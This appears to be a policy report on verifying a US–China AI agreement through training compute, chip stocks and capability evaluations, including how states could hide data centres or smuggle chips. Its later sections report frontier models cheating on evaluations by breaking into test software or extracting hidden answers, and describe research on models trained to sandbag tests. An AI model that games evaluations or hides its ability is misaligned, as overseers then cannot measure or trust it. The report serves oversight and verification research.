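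Rival states would find it harder to update a compute threshold. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either state could therefore block a lasting change that hurt its own companies. They could instead write a yearly reduction into the agreement, although they would have to choose from a wide range of possible rates. MIRI's main proposal for keeping thresholds from becoming outdated is to restrict research into better algorithms. Enforcing that would require whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers, which would take much more work from both states than counting operations.

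### Good enough for what?

The main argument for using compute anyway is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes this point, and adds that compute is easy to calculate and tends to rise with capability. Compute is also hard to game in one respect, since a developer who cuts it to stay below the threshold will usually get a weaker model. The paper calls compute externally verifiable too, but its example is a cloud company checking what its customers have used. The company can do this because it owns the chips and has the records, and a rival state would have neither.

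Critics object that training compute is too weak an indicator of danger. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) still sees a use for them but calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Compute is an imperfect guide to capability, which is an imperfect guide to harm. The paper concludes that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

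Heim and Koessler largely accept this. They want a compute threshold to serve as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards a model needs. MIRI's draft bans training based on compute alone, which these writers advise against. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer a limit on capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. If a single model could be catastrophic, testing it after training is too late. The disagreement therefore depends on how bad the worst case is, and on whether there is a safe interval between finishing a model and the harm it could do.

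In an agreement between rivals, a compute threshold works better as a filter for further scrutiny than as a limit that stops training. Stopping every run that crosses the threshold would turn each harmless large model into a diplomatic dispute, while requiring only a declaration and a set of tests would give its developer some extra paperwork. The filter still has a serious weakness because it misses dangerous models trained below the threshold, and distillation and better algorithms make such misses more likely each year.

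### Disputes over the count

Even two honest governments could report different training compute totals for the same model. Several of the differences are large enough to determine whether the model crosses a threshold.

- What counts as one run? Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then carries out three rounds of reinforcement learning at 5 × 10^24 each. No single stage reaches 10^26, but the total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the model crosses California's threshold in the third round. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the original run, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total in 2024. Yet by their own account the whole range of later improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.
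- Whose run is it? One company may adapt another's model. Under EU rules it normally becomes responsible as a developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Several companies could each stay below a third.
- Does discarded work count? If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the European Commission counts the computing behind all 100. It leaves out failed experiments and exploratory research. MIRI's definition of a training run, by contrast, takes in large-scale searches for the best training settings.
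- Does the teacher count? The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model in distillation. A student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore stay below the EU threshold even if its teacher used 10^26.
- Which parameters count? DeepSeek-V3 comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the parameters it uses for each token, and to about 6 × 10^25 with all of them. The lower figure is the right one, but the higher one would put the model well above the EU threshold.

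A more technical problem is that developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. If the 100,000 chips in the example switched to 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, they would reach 10^26 operations in about two weeks instead of four. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A state that wanted a lower total could argue that two 8-bit operations are worth one 16-bit operation, and halve its figure. MIRI's draft prevents this by using the higher of the raw count and the 16-bit equivalent.

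Negotiators could settle nearly all of this in a technical annex, but they could not remove the error in the estimates. The Commission accepts a margin of 30% around the figure a developer reports, so a report of 8 × 10^24 could mean a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves it uncertain whether the model crossed the threshold. A regulator can ask for the records in such cases. Between rivals, the simplest remedy is to start the duty at a lower reported figure, so that doubtful cases count as crossings.

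### How compute does on the three tests

A rival state cannot observe training compute without access to the chips or their records. It can estimate how much computing a country could do, and sometimes rule out a very large run, but it cannot tell how many operations went into a particular model or confirm a declared total.

Training compute gives a rival early warning only if the rival already knows about the run. Suppose a developer must declare a run one month before it starts, trains for a month, and then needs three more months of reinforcement learning and testing before the model could do harm. The declaration counts as crossing the threshold, so the lead time is five months. If the agreed response is an inspection that takes two months to arrange, the usable margin is 5 − 2 = 3 months. Without a declaration, the lead time starts when the run ends and is three months. If the rival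 then takes three months to discover the run, the margin is 3 − 3 − 2 = −2 months, so the inspection would come two months too late.

Training compute does somewhat better on resistance to dispute, because the two sides can agree on counting rules in advance. They would still argue about whether a secret run took place and whether a large total meant danger. Compute would therefore work best as a trigger for light duties such as advance declaration and testing, with a low threshold that the parties review every year. It is a weak basis for a ban or a pause, since the state that had to stop could reasonably say that a large total was very little evidence of danger.

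## Chip stocks and data centres

A training run can be over in a month, but the chips for it must first be made, shipped across borders and installed in a building with a large electricity supply. A state's chip stock therefore leaves traces long before training starts. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI depends on it.

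Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents so that they can add up different types. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

### Following chips from factory to customer

Almost every advanced AI chip depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips need, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip from the factory to its data centre. Washington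 could get the records more easily than Beijing could, since all these companies are in the United States or in places friendly to it.

Production records are least useful for the chips China makes itself. China probably produces AI processors in large numbers but lacks enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to finish them all, so an analyst who counted processors would overestimate Huawei's output of finished chips. A sanctioned buyer can also order through a front company, so the factory records the wrong customer.

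Epoch estimates the number of chips sold from the revenue that Nvidia and other vendors publish, then assigns the chips to owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips sold worldwide to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners.

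These figures lag because a vendor books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running. The figures also contain ordinary mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error over Oracle's chips that had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents. That was only 5% of the total, but it was nearly as large as the whole stock Epoch attributes to China.

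Customs data can reveal chips that the vendors' accounts miss, because two countries record the same shipment. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described a smuggler's order for servers with 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 64,000 H100s. But trade figures do not identify the chips inside a server, and some of the servers may be ordinary machines. Comparing customs records also misses shipments that a smuggler falsely describes in the same way to both customs offices.

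### Finding the buildings

A site with 100,000 H100s is easy to spot unless its owner tries to hide it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that the chips alone would use about 70 megawatts (MW). Servers and networking raise the total to about 150 MW, and denser hardware could raise it to 200 MW. Scher and colleagues compare a site with several hundred thousand chips to a small city, and note that even public satellite images show the transmission lines serving factories that use similar amounts of power.

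Cooling equipment is the best sign of a smaller data centre in satellite images. At about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s, a site needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1 MW it can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. At 0.1 MW it fits into a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten set the threshold at 10 MW partly because of a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his sample, the program found every site above 10 MW and missed every site below it. They caution that the threshold is based on this single analysis, and it assumes that nobody has disguised the data centres.

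Measuring a site is harder than recognising it. Epoch AI estimates power from the number and size of the cooling fans, and TechSpot reported that the result can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn. The observer must then estimate the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. An observer who saw the extra cooling but assumed the same type of chip would estimate only about 330,000.

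In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, and in September it ranked the site first among those operating, at about 946 MW. Such rankings cover the largest sites best. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's catalogue accounted for only about 15% of the world's AI chips, and Epoch warned in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Even a complete picture of a building may not show who uses it.

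Grid load and power contracts can reveal a data centre even when its roof hides the cooling equipment. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A state could build its data centre next to a smelter to disguise its load, or build a private power plant to keep the site out of the grid's records.

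Using electricity data to monitor data centres also requires the utility's cooperation. Scher and colleagues think governments would share this data more readily than most other intelligence because it is less sensitive. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* lists public sources that could expose a hidden project, including building permits, grid connection requests and water consumption. Most of the sources it names for these are American agencies' databases, so Beijing already has plenty of information to work with, and American sites are easier to watch than Chinese ones.

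### How many chips each side holds

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimates for China depend mainly on which chips they include.

| Holder | What the estimate includes | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| World | Chips sold by the end of 2025 | About 20 million |
| Five US companies | 71% of the world total | About 14 million |
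| China | Legal imports and domestic chips | About 1.1 million |
| China | Smuggled chips alone, through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million; median 660,000 |
| China | Shipments, smuggling, domestic output and rented Western capacity | About 2.7 million |
| China | Estimated need, worked out from AI workloads | About 2.8 million |

The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its low end is close to the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents documented in indictments and investigative reporting. The median is higher because much smuggling goes undetected. If the median is right, roughly a third of China's computing power arrived illegally.

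The last two rows come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article that checked a colleague's count of chips by estimating how much computing China's AI companies need. The two analysts did not compare figures until they had finished, so their agreement is some evidence for both estimates. The writer admits that the demand estimate involved a lot of guessing, and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to make them match.

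The five American companies hold about 13 times as much computing power as China on the narrowest count and about five times as much on the broadest. Both ratios could be correct, since the broadest count includes chips that China smuggled or rents in China's total.

Huawei's output is particularly uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, and was aiming for 400,000 of the 910 series. One forecast for 2026 gave Huawei about a quarter of China's new computing power. The forecast's 90% range for China's total was equivalent to 150,000 to 600,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, so Huawei's share could be about 40,000 to 150,000. The forecaster expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit production until the Chinese company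 CXMT makes more of it, and expected production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028.

### Smuggled, rented and scattered chips

In 2025 Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, contradicted him. The planned sites would average about 3,200 chips each. If each site stood alone, it would need only a few megawatts, making it smaller than anything Clymer's program found.

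Chips that stay abroad are a different problem, because a Chinese company can rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thinks such access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The theoretical limit is far higher. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that anyone can rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025.

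Negotiators would have to decide which country's total includes rented chips. If a Singaporean company owns chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, a count by location assigns them to Malaysia, a count by ownership to Singapore, and a count by use to China. Most public figures go by ownership, so they attribute most of the chips that the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic use to the companies that rent them out. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of use for five of the leading developers, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

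A state can also scatter chips that it owns. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would hold as much computing power as one site with 100,000, and each could look like an office building with a large air conditioning system. Since such sites might share one training run, Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement should concentrate on tracking chips through the supply chain and use searches for secret buildings as a supplement. Satellites also can't show where chips are inside a building. Baker adds that a state could hide chips at sites it has declared, for instance in a secret room, or move them to another part of the building during an inspection.

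### How long a covert site could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They expect that analysts could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They do not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a state would find 100,000 difficult to hide.

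Teague and colleagues conclude that underground halls or ordinary-looking factories are the most likely places to hide a data centre. They also considered the seabed, where cooling is easy and satellites would probably miss the heat except in calm, shallow water. The main obstacle there is repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures grew in proportion to the number of chips, a 100,000-chip site would stop about every half hour, and nobody could enter the sealed capsules to fix it. Building the site would also attract attention, since only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle power cables.

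These studies estimate how large a hidden site could be but not how long it could stay hidden, so any estimate of the duration depends on assumptions. If a rival has a 5% chance of discovering the site in each month, and construction takes 18 months and training takes one, the chance that the site stays secret throughout is 0.95^19, or about 38%. At 2% a month, it is 68%. If the state already has the chips running in an underground hall, only the month of training remains, and the chance of finishing it undetected is 95% even at the higher discovery rate.

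Observers therefore have the best chance of finding a covert site before it opens. Underground construction is especially hard for them to detect. The Hindu described declassified documents on a decades-long American effort to find and monitor more than 10,000 underground facilities worldwide, which hint at frustration within the government.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a known chip stock would take to complete a training run of a given size. Negotiators can use it to convert a chip count into days. The term comes from nuclear agreements, where it means the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

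At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example take about 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer could train an equally capable model a year later with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the same chips about 10 days.

| Chips, in H100-equivalents | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
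| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 750 | 10.6 years | 3.5 years | 14 months |

The middle row matters most for detection, because 10,000 chips is about the smallest cluster that satellites reliably find. Today a state would have to hide such a cluster for most of a year to finish the run, but in two years it would need only a month. The pace of this decline is uncertain. Across the range that Ho and colleagues gave for algorithmic progress, the 100,000-chip run would take between 5 and 16 days after one year. Scattering chips over many sites would also lower utilisation, and at 20% instead of 40%, every figure in the table doubles.

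To keep the breakout time constant, negotiators would have to cut the chip threshold to a third of its value each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025. If both trends continued, a threshold equal to 1% of the world's chips today would have to fall to about 0.1% of the world's chips a year from now, and it would soon cover many ordinary companies.

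Chips give the most warning when a state still has to acquire and install them. The hypothetical data centre with an 18-month lead time left a usable margin of five months. A state could instead reassign chips that already serve cloud customers. If training took one month, and further training and testing took three more before the model could do harm, the lead time would be only four months. A six-month response would then leave a margin of 4 − 6 = −2 months, even with instant detection and agreement.

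This also shows why Arnold's imagined case, in which a Chinese stockpile turns out to be for a national cloud service, is hard to resolve. Even if better intelligence convinced both governments that the chips were for a cloud service, the Americans could still be right to worry, because the operator could switch well-connected chips to training within days. A threshold on the size of the stock avoids the argument about purpose, but it would also catch every large cloud service.

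### What export controls do to the count

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so a count of China's chips partly reflects those controls. A small total may be the result of the controls rather than of restraint by Beijing, and a sudden rise may mean only that Washington has licensed more sales.

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, whose peak computing power is about the same as the H100's, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain barred. In the forecast that gave Huawei a quarter of China's new computing power in 2026, legally imported H200s supply about 60%, and the rest comes from smuggling and from Huawei chips made illegally abroad. H200 deliveries depend on both governments, since Beijing can discourage its companies from buying. Licensed sales are the easiest part of the stock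 to count, because Nvidia and the US Commerce Department have records of them. If Washington blocked these sales, China's stock would grow more slowly, but a larger share of it would come from sources that Washington has trouble tracking.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on rented computing capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies headquartered in China or about twenty other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips among buildings. The rule also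 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

The rule should make rented chips easier to count, because overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported. Malaysia's trade minister also said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But these records go to Washington and its partners, and Beijing has no reason to accept them as neutral evidence. They also give Chinese customers a reason to rent through intermediaries. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, suggests that suspected diversion can take years to resolve. The Commerce Department began investigating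 in 2024, and in November 2026 members of Trump's cabinet were still arguing over why it had not restricted sales to the company.

*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Washington issued the rule as Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese officials who already suspect a trap could reasonably ask whether a chip threshold would be another export control, this time one that China had signed. If the two sides agreed to freeze their stocks at current levels, China would be accepting a permanent disadvantage of between five and 13 to one. The naval treaty of 1922 is a discouraging precedent. It allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

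A common ceiling of, say, 5 million H100-equivalents would force American companies, which are already far above it, to shut down or hand over chips while China went on building. Washington would be very unlikely to agree to that.

China also has a practical reason to declare fewer chips than it has. An honest declaration would include smuggled chips, and American investigators could use it to work out how they arrived. It might help if Washington offered an amnesty, promising not to use declared figures to enforce its export controls, but any American administration would struggle to win domestic support for that. Even a perfect record of Nvidia's sales would become a worse guide to China's stock each year, because foreign chips will make up a shrinking share of it as Huawei's output grows.

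### How chip stocks do on the three tests

Chip stocks are much easier to observe than training compute. A rival can find large sites by satellite and estimate total supply from the accounts of a few companies, without the other side's consent. The errors in these estimates are still large compared with the differences that matter. If the threshold were 2 million H100-equivalents, China would be below it on recorded chips, slightly below it if the median estimate of smuggling were included, and above it if rented capacity were included.

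The main strength of chip stocks as an indicator is lead time, since a new data centre takes many months to build and equip. This lead time shrinks as more chips are installed and algorithms improve. The indicator should therefore trigger when a state builds a site or acquires chips, before the chips are running.

The indicator is weaker on resistance to dispute. The two sides could agree in advance on the unit and on how to treat rented chips, but they would still disagree about the number of smuggled chips and about what a large stock means. These disagreements are manageable if crossing the threshold only obliges a state to declare a site and explain its purpose, but they would probably wreck an agreement that required it to switch the chips off. A threshold triggered by each new site above about 100 MW would be easier to apply than one on national totals. Both sides could check it by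 satellite, and it would not write the present ratio between them into a treaty. It would miss scattered and hidden chips, which the two governments would need inspections to find.

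## Capability evaluation results

A capability evaluation tests what a finished AI system can do, so it measures the danger more directly than chips or training compute, which indicate what a developer could build. If two governments fear that AI will break into power grids, the most direct check is to let a model attack a replica network and record how far it gets.

### Tripwires and the developers' own thresholds

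Negotiators would first have to choose which abilities to test. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six that would justify costly safeguards, and called them tripwires:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately funded state programme to make far more damaging weapons of this kind
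- making professional persuasion much cheaper for each vote or opinion it changes
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately funded state
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable, unknown software flaws
- automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up

He looked for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and could carry either a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in losses or a smaller chance of causing more than $100 billion.

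Rival states would not fear all six equally. An amateur with a pathogen threatens both countries, but a government may want a model that strengthens its own hackers. According to Reuters, China's minister of state security wrote in September that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. An American official could see the same hacking ability as an advantage.

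Most tests are also far easier than causing the harm they are meant to warn of. A model that cannot answer questions about pathogens almost certainly cannot guide an amateur through making one, but a model that answers well may still be unable to. Karnofsky therefore wants each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run. In his example, a model coaches an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. The easier tests now give much less reassurance than they did. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, found that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting in chemistry and biology.

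The leading developers define their own thresholds in words. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level. Anthropic's judgement on biology was less clear-cut. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A rival government could cite that statement to argue that the model had crossed the threshold.

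### What a rival can test for itself

A state can test an open-weight model without asking anyone. UK AISI did this with two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares them with earlier closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer exercises. In one of the longer exercises, The Last Ones, an attacker takes over a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

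On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2, the better of the two Chinese models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a model released seven months before it. The estimate covers only hacking, and UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

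The safeguards on these models hardly got in the way. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply tried again.

Evaluators can also produce results quickly. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the release. They could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. On average, the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

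The testers also asked Kimi K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests. CAISI had already tested DeepSeek V3.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and such evaluations are becoming routine.

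Beijing has no comparable access to the leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. A Chinese agency could buy access through an intermediary, but filters would block its dangerous requests, so its results would reflect the filters as much as the model. The testers in the Kimi K3 comparison ran the American models with these safeguards off. UK AISI can do this because the developers treat it as a "trusted testing partner", a status that Chinese testers are very unlikely to get.

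Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer allows it. Scher and Thiergart point out that even with permission, testers must be sure they are testing the right model, since a developer could present a weaker version. They also need a way to run the test without exposing the model or the questions, which would require specially secured hardware or something similar.

If high scores on open-weight models brought new obligations, Chinese companies could avoid the obligations by keeping their next weights private, and both sides would then see less than they do now.

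### Joint testing without China

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes cooperate on testing AI models, but China is not among them. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI. They founded the network in November 2024. In an early exercise, they tested two open-weight models, France's Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with questions in ten languages. They wrote 6,000 new translated prompts and ran 40 longer hacking tasks.

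The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's July meeting in Seoul, held around the time it completed its first guidance document. The guidance covers how to choose tests, which settings to fix so that two laboratories' results are comparable, and how to get a model's best performance. A trigger between rivals would need similar guidance, and China could adopt much of this document without joining the network.

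The US–China talks on assessing models before release may begin with sharing evaluation methods, since Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent expects an exchange of "best practices". That is far less than sharing results, but neither side could accept the other's scores without it.

It is unclear who would do the testing on the Chinese side. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China has no specialised central body like the American one, and that several ministries and agencies share supervision of AI. Qualified testers may still exist, since Reuters reported that Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments. The American body is small, with an annual budget that Lee and Hedlin put at $15 million, against almost $90 million for UK AISI.

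Secrecy would also complicate joint testing. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be open about their methods but withhold sensitive biological, chemical and hacking material, because it could help attackers or leak into training data. That is sensible, but a rival would then receive scores for the most important dangers without seeing the questions behind them.

### One model, several scores

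Two honest testers can get very different results from the same model. A common reason is cheating, when a model takes a forbidden shortcut to the goal, such as breaking into the software that runs the test. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on some of the institute's hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

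Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 45 legitimately, passes 10 by cheating and fails 45. It scores 45% if the testers count cheating as failure, 50% (45 out of 90) if they exclude those 10 runs, and 55% if they count them as successes. If the agreement doesn't specify how to count cheating, whether a 50% trigger fires could depend on which method the testers choose.

In June 2026 this happened on a much larger scale to METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR times skilled people on more than 100 software tasks, which take between a few minutes and a day. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software.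 In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval | Above a 40-hour threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Thrown out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The lowest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR does not consider any of the three robust. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, and the 270-hour estimate is an extrapolation far beyond any task in the set.

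Rival states could reasonably disagree about whether a model that cheats on a test has failed it. The usual rule counts cheating as failure because the model did not do the work. But finding a way into the testers' own software is a hacking skill, and a real attacker follows no rules. METR judged that the model was not far beyond others partly from scores that OpenAI had shared with it, which a rival state would not have. Beijing would certainly also point out that OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

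The software around a model can affect its result as much as the scoring method does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what information the model can see as it works. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models because it tests every developer's model with the standard software. An agreement triggered by dangerous capabilities should probably use the higher figure, because anyone who wanted to misuse a model would choose the stronger software.

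Chance also affects small tests. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, ten new attempts would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so a trigger that fired on any complete success would depend partly on luck. Negotiators could demand more attempts, but they would have to decide whether to give each model equal tokens or equal money. One run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so equal money would give the Chinese model about 71 times as many runs.

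### Saturated tests and later gains

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. Better models then have little room to score higher, so the test cannot distinguish a slight improvement from a huge one. Tests can saturate quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, six months before Astra's results, the best score for any leading model was about 0.5%.

Each time a model solved most of a test, rivals would have to negotiate a replacement. They could instead agree at the start on a series of increasingly hard tests, with the hardest close to Karnofsky's limit evals. A model that solved most of one test would then move on to the next without further talks. But somebody would have to write the hard tests years before they were needed, and long tasks are expensive to run. Testers also have to read the records to rule out cheating, which UK AISI says slows down its results.

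A low score can also go out of date, because users can give a model better tools, let it use more computing on each question or train it further. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress (*Updates on AISI's work*). If someone finds a new way to make a closed model dangerous, its developer can add safeguards, but safeguards added to an open-weight model don't reach the copies people already hold. An agreement should therefore treat a score as the least a model can do and require new tests at fixed intervals.

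### Models that hold back or recognise the test

A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could train its model to do badly on tests. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and turned the exhaust controls fully on only during them.

In 2025 UK AISI ran a contest in which one team trained some models to underperform on evaluations and another tried ten methods of detecting them. The second team could not reliably tell these models from ordinary ones. Further training was the best way to recover their real ability, and training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore full performance. Some ordinary models also improved, so a higher score did not prove deliberate underperformance. A state can train a rival's model further if it holds the published weights, but usually not if it only buys access.

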